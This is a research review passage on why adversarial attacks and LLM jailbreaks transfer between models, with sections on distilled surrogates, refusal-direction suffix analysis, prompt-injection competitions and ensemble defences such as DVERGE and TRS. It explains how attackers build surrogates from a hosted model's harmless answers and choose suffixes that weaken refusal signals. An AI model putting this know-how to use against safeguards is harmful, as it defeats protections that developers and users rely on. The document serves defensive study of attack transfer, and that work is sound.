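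These results are compatible with the interference account, which traces transfer to similar arrangements of features inside the models. "Similar representations" can mean similar coordinates or similar relations between features. Two maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other with east at the top, give every building different coordinates but show the same distances and angles between buildings. "Move two centimetres up" leads to different places on the two maps, but "go from the station to the church" leads to the same place. A representation attack is like the first instruction, and an input attack is like the second. Rotation does not change the angles that Stevinson and colleagues use to predict input attacks, so their result agrees with Gupta and colleagues'.

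Real models can have similar representations by one measure but not by another. Gupta and colleagues also used a similarity score called CKA, which depends on how a model's representations of different inputs relate to each other and ignores rotations. Some unrelated language models scored as high as 0.99 on CKA even though their representations had almost no cosine similarity.

The algebra in Gupta and colleagues' proof also works if $Q$ stretches the representation instead of rotating it. Suppose we double one of a network's internal numbers and halve the weight that reads it. The angles between the network's features change, but its outputs stay the same, and so do the input attacks against it. Similar angles can therefore lead to shared input attacks but aren't required for them. In Stevinson and colleagues' linear networks, the networks must instead match in how strongly each input value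 moves each class score, which is given by the product $W_d W_e$. Under the interference account, one reason for this product to be similar in separately trained networks is that correlations in the data push them towards similar arrangements.

A general similarity score may therefore be a poor guide to transfer. Klause and Bunzel (2025), in *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, compared 20 image classifiers and found no consistent correlation between CKA and transfer. But the test was weak because CKA scores ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 and most attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, leaving little variation to explain.

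### Transfer to hand-designed features

A classifier that doesn't learn its features provides another test, since it can't have learned the same internal encoding as the surrogate. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of classifier that use histograms of oriented gradients, a method that divides an image into cells and measures how strongly edges run in each direction. (The gradients here are changes in brightness, not gradients of the loss.) It used attacks built on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. At a budget of 4/255, the single-step attack cut the classifiers' accuracy by 16.6% to 59.1% of its original value.

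Those figures probably overstate transfer, because Hsain and colleagues measured accuracy on the same images that the classifiers had trained on. They had also estimated accuracy on images held out of training when choosing the classifiers' settings. These are the results for their basic version of the edge counts, in per cent:

| Classifier | Held-out images, no attack | Training images, no attack | Training images, one-step attack | Training images, ten-step attack |
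|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 26.9 | 54.3 | 30.4 | 37.0 |
| Decision tree | 23.4 | 35.2 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| Linear support vector machine | 41.3 | 42.0 | 27.4 | 32.5 |
| Kernel support vector machine | 33.4 | 74.3 | 31.0 | 43.2 |

The kernel support vector machine seems to lose more than half its accuracy under the one-step attack, but its remaining accuracy is almost the same as its accuracy on unattacked images it hadn't seen. The attack may mostly have stopped it from recognising images it had memorised. Random noise might do the same, but Hsain and colleagues don't report that comparison. The linear support vector machine is better evidence because it had memorised very little and still lost about a third of its accuracy.

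The one-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack in all 32 combinations of classifier and settings. Hsain and colleagues call this a reversal of the usual order, but the same reversal occurred when they transferred the attacks to AlexNet, an ordinary neural network. The likely cause, as in the ImageNet benchmark, is that the extra steps overfit to the surrogate.

The linear classifier's losses suggest that the target doesn't need a learned representation like the surrogate's for an attack to transfer. They favour the view that models rely on the same fragile features, here faint edges, and they also fit the linear account. Interference is a less natural explanation, because a classifier that scores ten classes from 384 edge counts doesn't need to crowd them together.

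### Transfer between deepfake detectors

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* examines which kinds of similarity between learned models matter for transfer. It compares 60 detectors, built from six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (on general photographs or on face recognition) and five sets of training data. The attacks aim to make detectors classify manipulated images as real, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. One is a version of AutoAttack, and the other searches for perturbations that still work after small rotations, shifts and added noise.

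For each property, the study compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that didn't, while holding the other properties fixed. The table gives the increase in transfer success, in percentage points:

| Property shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Transformation-resistant attack |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.34 | 13.48 |
| Pretraining | 9.39 | 21.25 |
| Training data | 3.19 | 19.03 |
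| Broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.73 | 7.12 |

These differences are large, given that success rates averaged only 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for the other attack. Both attacks almost always fooled the detectors they were built on, so weak attacks don't explain the low averages. The averages also don't show that the targets were robust, because success averaged 64.48% for an attacker who could choose the best attack and surrogate for each image, even without surrogates that had the target's design or its full set of manipulated training images. But this attacker would need feedback from the target to choose, and could still use surrogates with the same pretraining as the target.

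The pretraining result is the most useful for separating the explanations. Of the 870 comparisons behind it, 750 involved two different network designs, which have no common set of internal coordinates, so shared coordinates can't be the main reason that shared pretraining helped. A better explanation is that the detectors learned similar fragile features during pretraining and kept them after fine-tuning. This also fits Li and colleagues' finding that fragile features depend on how a model learns as well as on the images it learns from.

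Interference might still play a part. Each detector only distinguishes real images from manipulated ones, so its final layer doesn't have to separate many classes, but similar pretraining could produce similar interference in earlier layers. The study can't rule this out because it didn't measure representations and trained each configuration only once.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

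Wiedeman and Wang (2021), in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that separately trained networks extract features that differ by little more than a linear map and a shift. They then trained pairs of networks together, with a penalty for linear correlation between their features. Attacks transferred considerably less between these networks, especially at smaller perturbation budgets, while accuracy on unaltered images hardly changed. Two networks can thus be equally accurate on natural images without sharing many of their weaknesses. But the penalty probably also changed how the networks respond to altered images, so the experiment can't show whether transfer requires similar representations when those responses match.

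A stricter version would train the second network to copy the first one's outputs on natural and randomly noisy images, while still penalising similar features. This training should exclude attacked images, because including them would build in the transfer the experiment is meant to test. If attacks still transferred, similar behaviour around natural images would be enough for transfer. If they didn't, transfer would also require the networks to encode their inputs in related ways.

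Stevinson and colleagues' experiments changed shared features and interference together, so separating their effects needs a different test. Researchers could fix the directions that represent the classes in a narrow final layer before training. Some pairs of networks would learn from the same data but with the classes arranged differently. Other pairs would use the same arrangement, but a faint pattern would predict the label in only one network's training images. Removing the pattern from one network's data should reduce transfer more if shared features drive it, while changing the arrangement should matter more if interference in that layer does. Either change could also make the networks' gradients less alike, so measuring gradient alignment alone wouldn't show which one drives transfer.

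## Whether the explanations for image classifiers hold for language-model jailbreaks

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers. The explanations may not apply to jailbreaks, because text, refusal training and the attacks all work differently.

### How jailbreaks differ from altered images

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can change text only by swapping one token (a word or part of a word) for another. Gradients can suggest promising swaps, but text has no close equivalent of the perturbation budget ε. The linear account attributes attacks to the sum of thousands of tiny changes, so it doesn't apply directly to text. Something similar may still happen inside the model, where each token becomes a list of numbers.

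Language models also learn to refuse late in training. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers and refusals. Two models could share a jailbreak because their refusal training left the same gap. An ordinary image classifier has no close counterpart to this kind of gap.

Some jailbreaks add an adversarial suffix to a harmful request. The suffix is a string of apparent nonsense that a search algorithm has found, and these attacks resemble image perturbations. Other jailbreaks disguise the request with a cipher or place it in a story or role-play. The model interprets a role-play jailbreak much as a person would, and its mistake is to comply. Non-robust features, which people usually can't make sense of, therefore describe that kind of attack poorly.

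### Attack strength and similar representations

The broadest study of why jailbreaks transfer is *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026). Its first version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), describes the measurements. The researchers tested 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from every model.

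Another language model scored each answer from 0, for a refusal or an irrelevant reply, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one. A jailbreak's strength was the average of its ten scores on the surrogate. The jailbreak succeeded if at least one of its ten scores on the target was 0.5 or higher, since a real attacker can keep trying. Nine scores of 0 and one of 0.9 would give a strength of only 0.09 on the surrogate, but would count as a success on the target.

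To compare two models, Angell and colleagues gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the representations at a layer 80% of the way through each model. For every prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest representations. If $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the two models' complete lists of prompt-and-neighbour pairs, then

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G_1 \cap G_2|}{|G_1 \cup G_2|}$$

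If the models agree on 60 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, they share 60 out of 140 distinct neighbours, for a similarity of 0.43. As with CKA, rotating a representation does not change this score.

The researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model (the surrogate) predicted its success on another (the target), using a score called AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target was stronger on the surrogate than a randomly chosen one that failed. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The researchers averaged the scores for the two directions of transfer.

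No pair of highly similar models had a low score, but some dissimilar pairs had high scores. In a February 2026 talk, Angell called the overall correlation loose. It was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large, and three of those are Llama models of the same size.

Angell and colleagues also chose the layer that best predicted transfer, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance. A high AUROC doesn't mean that transfer is common, because AUROC measures ranking rather than the transfer rate. If only ten prompts worked on the target and they were the ten strongest on the surrogate, the AUROC would be a perfect 1.

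Role-play jailbreaks transferred far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues think this is because natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of particular models. Ciphers could also transfer less often because some models can't decode the disguised request, and so can't give a harmful answer to it.

Angell also considered whether interference could explain these attacks. A suffix that weakens a model's internal refusal signal fits this explanation quite well. Angell was less sure that interference explains why role-play jailbreaks, the most successful kind in the study, transfer between models, and suggested that different attacks may work by different mechanisms.

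### Whether making models similar makes jailbreaks transfer

Similar models often come from the same family, so they may also share training data and safety training. To go beyond correlation, Angell and colleagues deliberately made some models more similar through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The student served as the surrogate and the teacher as the target.

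The researchers trained three student models on answers that teachers from other model families gave to 52,000 harmless instructions. They added 5,120 of the student's own refusals, because this kind of training can otherwise remove a model's safeguards. The students never saw a teacher's answer to a harmful request. In the largest pair, a Gemma teacher and a Qwen student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, so the two models agreed on about 59 of every 100 neighbours, up from 44. In the other two pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

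Transfer improved on two tests. Among the original 10,329 prompts, those that were strong against the distilled student did better against the teacher than those that were strong against the student before distillation. New attacks built on distilled students also transferred better than new attacks built on undistilled ones, at every level of strength tested. The gains were small for the smallest models and larger for the biggest pair.

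The first test is weaker than it sounds because the prompts and the teacher stayed the same, and distillation changed only which prompts counted as strong against the student. Suppose 100 prompts are strong before distillation and score an average of 0.3 against the teacher, while the 40 that are still strong afterwards average 0.5. Strength against the student now better predicts strength against the teacher, but a student that had simply become harder to jailbreak might produce the same numbers, because only the most powerful prompts would still work on it. This is plausible, since Angell reported that one Qwen student became much more resistant to a well-known role-play jailbreak after learning from a Llama teacher that already resisted it.

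The newly built attacks are better evidence of cause, but the experiment needs another control, a student that learns from an unrelated teacher. If attacks built on that student also transferred better to the original target, the improvement would come from further training rather than similarity to the target. A listener asked whether the Qwen student's resistance came from its teacher or was a side effect of the training, and Angell said there might not be enough evidence to tell.

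Another listener pointed out that a model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Similar representations of harmless prompts therefore can't be enough to make two models share jailbreaks. Angell agreed that one could construct such a counterexample, and had already said that similarity might be a proxy for something else. The experiment doesn't show that similar representations cause jailbreaks to transfer, but it does show that imitating a target's harmless answers can produce a better surrogate. This matters for security because anyone can collect such answers from a hosted model without sending it a suspicious request.

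### What a successful suffix does inside a model

*Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tested adversarial suffixes on 13 open models of the time and found that they transferred poorly and inconsistently, despite their reputation for transferring easily. Models trained on preferences between answers were very hard to jailbreak even with suffixes built using those same models, so some of the transfer failures happened because the targets were robust, not because the models lacked shared weaknesses.

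Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that distinguish suffixes that transfer from those that don't. They built 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests on each of four fairly small models. They then tried each suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 suffix-request pairs per model. Most of the study therefore concerns transfer from one request to another on the same model.

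The analysis relies on a model's refusal direction, the difference between its average representation of harmful prompts and its average representation of harmless ones. Let $v$ be this direction, scaled to length 1, let $a$ be the representation of a request and let $a'$ be its representation with the suffix added. The three properties are:

- **Refusal signal:** how strongly the request alone activates the direction, $a \cdot v$.
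- **Push:** how much the suffix reduces that signal, $(a - a') \cdot v$.
- **Orthogonal shift:** how far the suffix moves the representation in all other directions.

Suppose a suffix lowers the signal from 8 to 3 and moves the representation a total distance of 13. The push is then 5, and the orthogonal shift is 12, because $5^2 + 12^2 = 13^2$.

Ball and colleagues estimated the three effects together. Each number below is the change in the log-odds of success when a property rises by one standard deviation and the others stay at their averages:

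| Property | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal signal | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 (not significant) |
| Push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

For Qwen, a one-standard-deviation increase in push multiplied the odds by about 21, enough to raise a 5% chance of success to 53%. Push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna. The similarity in meaning between two requests accounted for less than 5% of the variation in every model.

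Suffixes built on Llama 3.2 worked fairly often on Qwen, which is easier to jailbreak, but suffixes built on Qwen almost never worked on Llama 3.2. Similarity between the models can't explain this difference, because it is the same in both directions. A likely reason is that a suffix has to be stronger to work on Llama 3.2 at all. Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions, which hides the difference.

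Ball and colleagues also tested their findings by intervening. They reworded requests and found that a weaker refusal signal made them easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were only −0.18 for Llama 3.2 and −0.08 for Qwen, or about 3% and less than 1% of the variation. They also changed the search to favour suffixes with more push. At the best of six settings, the success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.38% to 2.14%, but the strongest settings made the attack less effective than before. In a smaller test, favouring a larger orthogonal shift raised the success rate from 1.45% to 2.65%.

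So push probably affects whether a suffix works on a given model, but these interventions didn't test transfer between models. Push also has the same drawback as gradient alignment in image classifiers. Weakening the refusal signal is close to what jailbreaking a model means, so push doesn't explain why the same nonsense suffix weakens that signal in two separately trained models.

The mechanism may extend beyond suffixes. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a direction from a model's responses to one class of jailbreaks and used it to make quite different classes less effective. This is evidence of a common mechanism within a model, but different models may not share it.

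### Three possible causes and their predictions

Jailbreaks might transfer because models represent requests in similar ways, because they had similar safety training, or because they learned from much the same text. These causes can overlap, since models that read the same text may well represent requests alike, but they make different predictions about a newly trained model:

| Possible cause | The new model should share most jailbreaks with | Sharing should fall if the developer changes |
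|---|---|---|
| Shared representations of requests | Models that arrange requests similarly, whoever built them | How the model represents requests, even with the same safety training |
| Similar safety training | Models that learned to refuse from similar examples | The safety data or method, even with the same pretrained model |
| Shared training data | Models pretrained on similar text | The pretraining text |

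Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of these predictions so far in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, which another team had pretrained on 25 different text collections, with three separate runs per collection. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and compared how often each prompt got past each model's refusal.

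| What two models share, besides safety training | Correlation between their failure rates | Chance that a prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 |
| The same text, but separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 |

The correlations include a correction for sampling noise, and "reliably" means at least nine times in ten.

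Shared training data is a weak explanation here. Repeating the pretraining on the same text lowered the correlation by 0.173, and switching to different text lowered it by only another 0.032. The text mattered more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation between models. The 25 collections differ partly in how their makers filtered the text, so some may resemble each other, and the experiment could understate the effect of truly different data.

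Similar safety training can't be the whole explanation either, because models with identical safety training still had noticeably different weaknesses. Chang and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with other public safety data and found almost the same gap between models from one run and models from separate runs (0.178, compared with 0.175). Safety training could still be a partial cause, because even models trained on different text had a correlation of 0.779, and all of them had learned to refuse from the same examples. Comparing copies of one pretrained model that were given different safety training would show how much of that agreement the safety training explains.

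The shared-representation view would still hold if separate runs on the same text ended up representing requests differently. This could happen, as it did in the small artificial networks where the data allowed several arrangements of the classes and attacks rarely transferred. Small differences seem to be enough to change the outcome of training. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same starting weights and data order, but on their own hardware and software, the resulting models' correlation with the originals was only about 0.84.

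If a developer retrains a model from scratch, the strongest known jailbreaks will probably still work. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke models from another run, trained on the same text, 93% as often. But the most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in only 27% of comparisons between models from separate runs, compared with 67% between models from the same run. These models are tiny by current standards, and the study used existing prompts instead of building new ones on each model, so larger models or purpose-built attacks might behave differently.

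*One Leak Away* (2025) found that representations in Llama-2-7b-chat could predict, with about 75% accuracy or more, which jailbreaks would transfer to a fine-tuned version that the predictor hadn't seen. Llama-2-7b-chat had already had safety training, so its descendants inherited both its representations and its refusals, and the result can't show which of these explains the transfer. The result also fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that attacks on internal representations transfer between closely related models.

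### Measured transfer in 2026

*SoK* (2026), a survey with its own measurements, found an average transfer rate of about 43% for the best attack it compared. It attributes that attack's success to language models' shared tendency to continue a text in the way it began. If that is right, some jailbreaks transfer because all these models learned to predict text, which is a more general cause than any of the three above.

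Attacks that defeat strong models also tend to work on weaker ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. The attacks were instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while working, rather than jailbreaks in the usual sense. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models transferred at rates of 44% to 81%, while those from weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. Ball and colleagues found the same asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which most successful attacks were specific to one model and one kind of misbehaviour, though a significant minority worked much more widely. More capable models were not clearly better at resisting transferred attacks.

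A September 2026 podcast suggests that small open models can be useful surrogates for frontier systems, even though that asymmetry should make them poor ones. According to the description of CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards*, its guest Matt Fredrikson, who runs the AI security company Gray Swan, describes jailbreaks that people found on small open models and that "transferred straight to frontier systems". The description gives no study, model or success rate. It may refer to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), which Fredrikson co-wrote and which reported that suffixes built on small open models worked on commercial chatbots of the time. If so, the result is out of date, because according to Angell such suffixes no longer work well on most models.

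A more recent paper, *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), reports a much more modest result. It used an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters to learn which existing jailbreaks to choose, then applied those choices to xAI's Grok and succeeded 21% of the time in a test it describes as preliminary. The test transferred a preference among known attacks, which is a weaker result than transferring a new attack built on the small model.

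A jailbreak described as "universal" may not work on more than one system. The universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test had to work across only one area of harm on a single system. An unpublished claim to have a jailbreak that works on every model is not evidence of transfer until someone reports which models they tested, how they judged the answers and how often the attack worked.

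## What a defence built on the cause would have to do

A root-cause defence changes the property that makes models vulnerable, instead of blocking known attacks. It would have to meet four requirements:

1. Developers can measure the supposed cause before anyone attacks the model.
2. They can reduce it by changing the model, its data or its training.
3. Reducing it makes both transfer attacks and white-box attacks less successful, even when attackers know how the defence works.
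4. The model stays accurate enough on unaltered inputs to be worth using.

The first requirement rules out circular explanations. If successful attacks are the only sign of the cause, a developer learns nothing new by finding less of it in a robust model. The second lets researchers test the cause by experiment, which matters because two properties can be correlated without either causing the other.

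Most defences have failed on the third. According to *Does simple trump complex?* (2025), the standard test is now AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that it reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. But an attacker who knows the defence can go beyond a fixed set of attacks, for example by training a surrogate with the same method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues found that similar defences leave similar weaknesses, so the test must include such surrogates.

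A defence that removes a cause should also resist attacks its developers didn't plan for. Training on a list of attacks often doesn't achieve this. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) trained detectors on several attacks at once, then repeated the training with one left out. Leaving out any one of the attacks raised the attackers' success rate in every scenario.

### Failing differently and failing less

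Developers can try to make several models fail on different inputs, or to make each model fail less. If the models fail on different inputs, attacks stop transferring between them, but each model may still be as easy to attack directly. Removing the underlying weakness from each model would stop both direct and transferred attacks.

Suppose a system takes a majority vote of three models, and an attacker has an input that already fools one of them. Each of the other two independently falls for it with probability $t$, the transfer rate. The vote gives the right answer only if both of them do, so

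$$P(\text{vote fails}) = 1 - (1-t)^2$$

In their artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer rates of 5%, 33% and 98% as the correlations in the data grew stronger. At 5%, the attack defeats the vote about 10% of the time. At 33% it does so 55% of the time, and at 98% nearly always. If the other two models always fell for the same inputs instead of failing independently, a transfer rate of 33% would defeat the vote only 33% of the time.

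The formula covers an attack built on one model. An attacker who knows all three can do much better, even if the models' gradients are all at right angles, so that a small attack on one model hardly affects the others. If the gradients also have equal lengths, a perturbation midway between two of them has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71, with each. It therefore does 71% as much damage to each of the two models as an attack of the same size aimed at that model alone. A budget 41% larger makes up the difference, and two wrong models are enough to defeat the vote. A perturbation that affects all $N$ models equally has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{N}$ with each gradient, which is 0.58 for three models and 0.35 for eight.

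Diversity therefore makes a white-box attack harder, but the difficulty grows slowly as models are added. *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) likewise concludes that an ensemble is only as strong as its weakest majority. Combinations of attack detectors have the same problem. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) evaded a group of detectors with only slightly more distortion than the strongest one required alone.

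### Separating the models' fragile features

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, tried to make the networks in an ensemble rely on different non-robust features. Training repeats these steps for every pair of networks, $f_i$ and $f_j$:

1. Take a training image $x$, say of a car, and an unrelated image $x_s$, say of a frog.
2. Alter the frog, within a budget ε, until one layer $l$ of $f_j$ responds to it as it does to the car:

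$$x'_j = \arg\min_z \big\lVert f_j^{\,l}(z) - f_j^{\,l}(x)\big\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{with} \quad \lVert z - x_s\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

3. Train $f_i$ to label the altered image "frog".

The altered image still looks like a frog, so whatever makes $f_j$ respond to it as a car is part of that network's weakness. If $y_s$ is the frog's correct label, each network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j\neq i} L\big(f_i,\, x'_j,\, y_s\big)\Big]$$

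The networks take turns, so each one learns to ignore the patterns that currently fool the others. It can do this by switching to different fragile patterns. Adversarial training attacks $f_i$ itself, which pushes the network towards robust features instead.

In an ensemble of three small networks trained on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another. With ADP, an earlier method that encourages variety among the labels the networks do not rank first, the rate was 60% to 70%. With GAL, another earlier method that makes the networks' gradients less alike, more than 80% of attacks still transferred between two of the three networks.

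The next table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of whole ensembles of three networks at a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255). Yang and colleagues tried 30 transfer attacks on each image and counted the ensemble as correct on that image only if it withstood all 30.

| Training | No attack | Transfer attacks from ordinary ensembles | White-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DVERGE | 91.3 | 51.0 | 2.2 |
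| Adversarial training | 77.2 | 73.2 | 48.2 |
| DVERGE and adversarial training | 81.4 | 75.3 | 44.1 |

DVERGE gave substantial protection against transfer and lost only 2.6 points of ordinary accuracy. At transfer rates of 3% to 6%, the voting formula would predict that an attack built on one network defeats a vote 6% to 12% of the time, though the comparison is rough because DVERGE averages the networks' outputs. But a white-box attack that used all three networks at once left almost no correct answers. Yang and colleagues expected this, because their method spreads the weakness among the networks without eliminating it.

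Accuracy against transfer attacks fell from 51.0% to 23.8% when the attacker trained the surrogates with DVERGE too. Using eight networks instead of three raised accuracy to 65.0% against ordinary surrogates, 32.0% against DVERGE surrogates and 10.7% against white-box attacks.

The training sometimes leaves two networks vulnerable to many of the same attacks. In one ensemble of five, trained with a larger budget than the one Yang and colleagues finally chose, 79% of the attacks built on the second network fooled the fourth, and 48% of those built on the fourth fooled the second. Two networks can apparently develop similar weaknesses that differ from those of the rest.

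The table also makes it possible to put a figure on the fourth requirement. Suppose a share $a$ of all inputs are white-box attacks and every mistake costs the same. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training loses 16.7 points on unaltered images and gains 48.2 on attacked ones, so it pays off when

$$48.2\,a > 16.7\,(1-a)$$

This means attacks have to make up more than 26% of inputs before the loss of accuracy is worth accepting. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the threshold drops to about 3%. For DVERGE, it is about 5% if the two do equal harm and the only attacks are those transferred from ordinary ensembles. The acceptable loss of accuracy therefore depends on how often attackers try and how much harm they can do.

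### Reducing gradient alignment

*TRS* (2021) starts from the linear account's idea that attacks transfer when gradients align, and proves that misaligned gradients aren't enough to prevent transfer. Two networks can have perpendicular gradients at almost every point while their decision boundaries are very close together. This can happen when the loss curves sharply, because the gradient at the original image is then a poor predictor of how the loss changes a short distance away.

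The paper bounds the chance that a targeted attack with an overall size of at most ε fools both of two networks, $F$ and $G$:

$$P(\text{transfer}) \le \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the networks' average losses on unaltered images, and $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss that either network gives the attacker's chosen label before the attack. $B$ is the largest gradient, $S$ is the highest cosine between the two networks' gradients, and β is the fastest rate at which either gradient can change. The bound holds only when the denominator is positive.

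Suppose both average losses are 0.1, $\ell_{\min}$ is 4, $B$ is 2 and ε is 0.5. With β = 1, making fully aligned gradients perpendicular lowers the bound only from 11% to 10%. With β = 6, the bound is 40% for aligned gradients and still 25% for perpendicular ones, so smoothness matters more than alignment in this example. Nobody can compute the worst-case values of $S$, $B$ and β for a large network, so the theorem can guide training but can't certify a defence.

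The TRS training objective adds two penalties to the ordinary loss for each pair of networks:

$$\lambda_a\,\big|\cos(\nabla \ell_F, \nabla \ell_G)\big| \;+\; \lambda_b \max_{\lVert \hat x - x\rVert_\infty \le \delta}\Big(\lVert\nabla \ell_F(\hat x)\rVert_2 + \lVert\nabla \ell_G(\hat x)\rVert_2\Big)$$

The constants $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_b$ weight the two penalties. The first penalty makes the gradients perpendicular. It uses the absolute value of their cosine because minimising the cosine itself would favour opposite gradients, which would make the networks contradict each other. The second penalty searches near each image for the point with the largest gradients and shrinks them there.

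The paper reports these accuracies for ensembles on CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Training | One-step attack, ε = 0.02 | 50-step attack, ε = 0.01 | 50-step attack, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First penalty only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| First penalty, with gradients shrunk only at the image itself | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |

The first row looks like gradient masking, because the ensemble kept more than half its accuracy under a one-step attack but lost all of it under a longer attack with half the budget. Making gradients perpendicular gave no real protection against an attacker with full access.

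TRS did better partly because its second penalty, which smooths the networks, shrinks their gradients as well as making the networks differ. Demontis and colleagues showed that a model with smaller gradients is harder to attack by any route. In the TRS experiments, the smoothing penalty contributed slightly more to robustness than the alignment penalty.

### How the diversity defences held up

Researchers have since developed attacks specifically for ensembles of networks. A standard white-box attack adds up the gradients of all the networks in an ensemble. If developers have deliberately made those gradients different, the gradients can partly cancel out, as happened when Liu and colleagues averaged many classifiers. *MORA* (2022) introduces an attack that instead changes how much weight each network gets.

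*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) found that none of the individual networks in DVERGE, ADP and TRS ensembles was robust by itself, although they resisted attacks built on one another. The paper describes this as the expected result of training against transfer. It also tested ensembles that answer each input with one network chosen at random. An attack called ARC did more damage to them than a standard gradient attack, by a large margin for DVERGE and TRS, so the standard test had overstated the robustness of the randomised ensembles.

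In *CARE* (2024), ensembles did no better on data from security applications. Two attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against every kind of ensemble tested except one made of deep networks, and attacks adapted to the defence were even more effective.

### What each explanation implies

The linear account implies that designers should use less linear components. Researchers can measure linearity without attacking a model, as Szymkowiak and colleagues did by measuring how soon a linear prediction fails. Radial-basis networks, which are far from linear, also repeated relatively few of another network's mistakes. But networks trained to resist attacks are more linear than ordinary ones, so reducing linearity could easily make a network less resistant. Less linear components may also make networks harder to train. The version of the account that is consistent with later evidence implies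 instead that models should have shallower slopes that differ from one model to another, which is roughly what TRS is designed to produce. TRS meets the second requirement, but its accuracy of 15.1% under a 50-step white-box attack at a budget of 0.02 falls well short of the third.

If shared non-robust features are the cause, developers need data without those features or training that ignores them. Producing such data is difficult because a feature counts as non-robust only if some permitted change reverses it, so a developer has to attack the feature to classify it. The classification also depends on how large a change is permitted, since a pattern that survives a change of 4/255 may not survive one of 8/255.

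Rebuilding the training images from a robust network gave almost no protection at 8/255, and the method requires adversarially training a network first. Adversarial training remains the most effective way to reduce reliance on fragile features. It does well on the white-box half of the third requirement, but it greatly reduces accuracy, and adversarially trained models still share weaknesses.

The interference account is strongest on measurement. Researchers can compute the overlap between features from the weights alone in a small network or in the final layer of a large one. They can also reduce this overlap. In the artificial task, attacks stopped working when every class had its own dimension.

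In image classifiers, by contrast, widening the final layer of vision transformers greatly reduced the overlap but didn't make attacks less successful. The method would also be hard to scale. Giving each token in Llama 3 8B's vocabulary its own dimension would make the model's representation about 31 times as wide, and a square weight matrix between two layers of that width would have nearly a thousand times as many entries.

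A less demanding option is to keep the overlap but arrange the features differently in each model. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial networks, attacks rarely transferred between networks with different arrangements, but networks with this much overlap still got most inputs wrong when attacked directly.

A more basic problem is that a model's representations can be made dissimilar just by rotating its internal coordinates. This is easy to do and measure, and it doesn't reduce accuracy, but Gupta and colleagues proved that it does nothing against input attacks.

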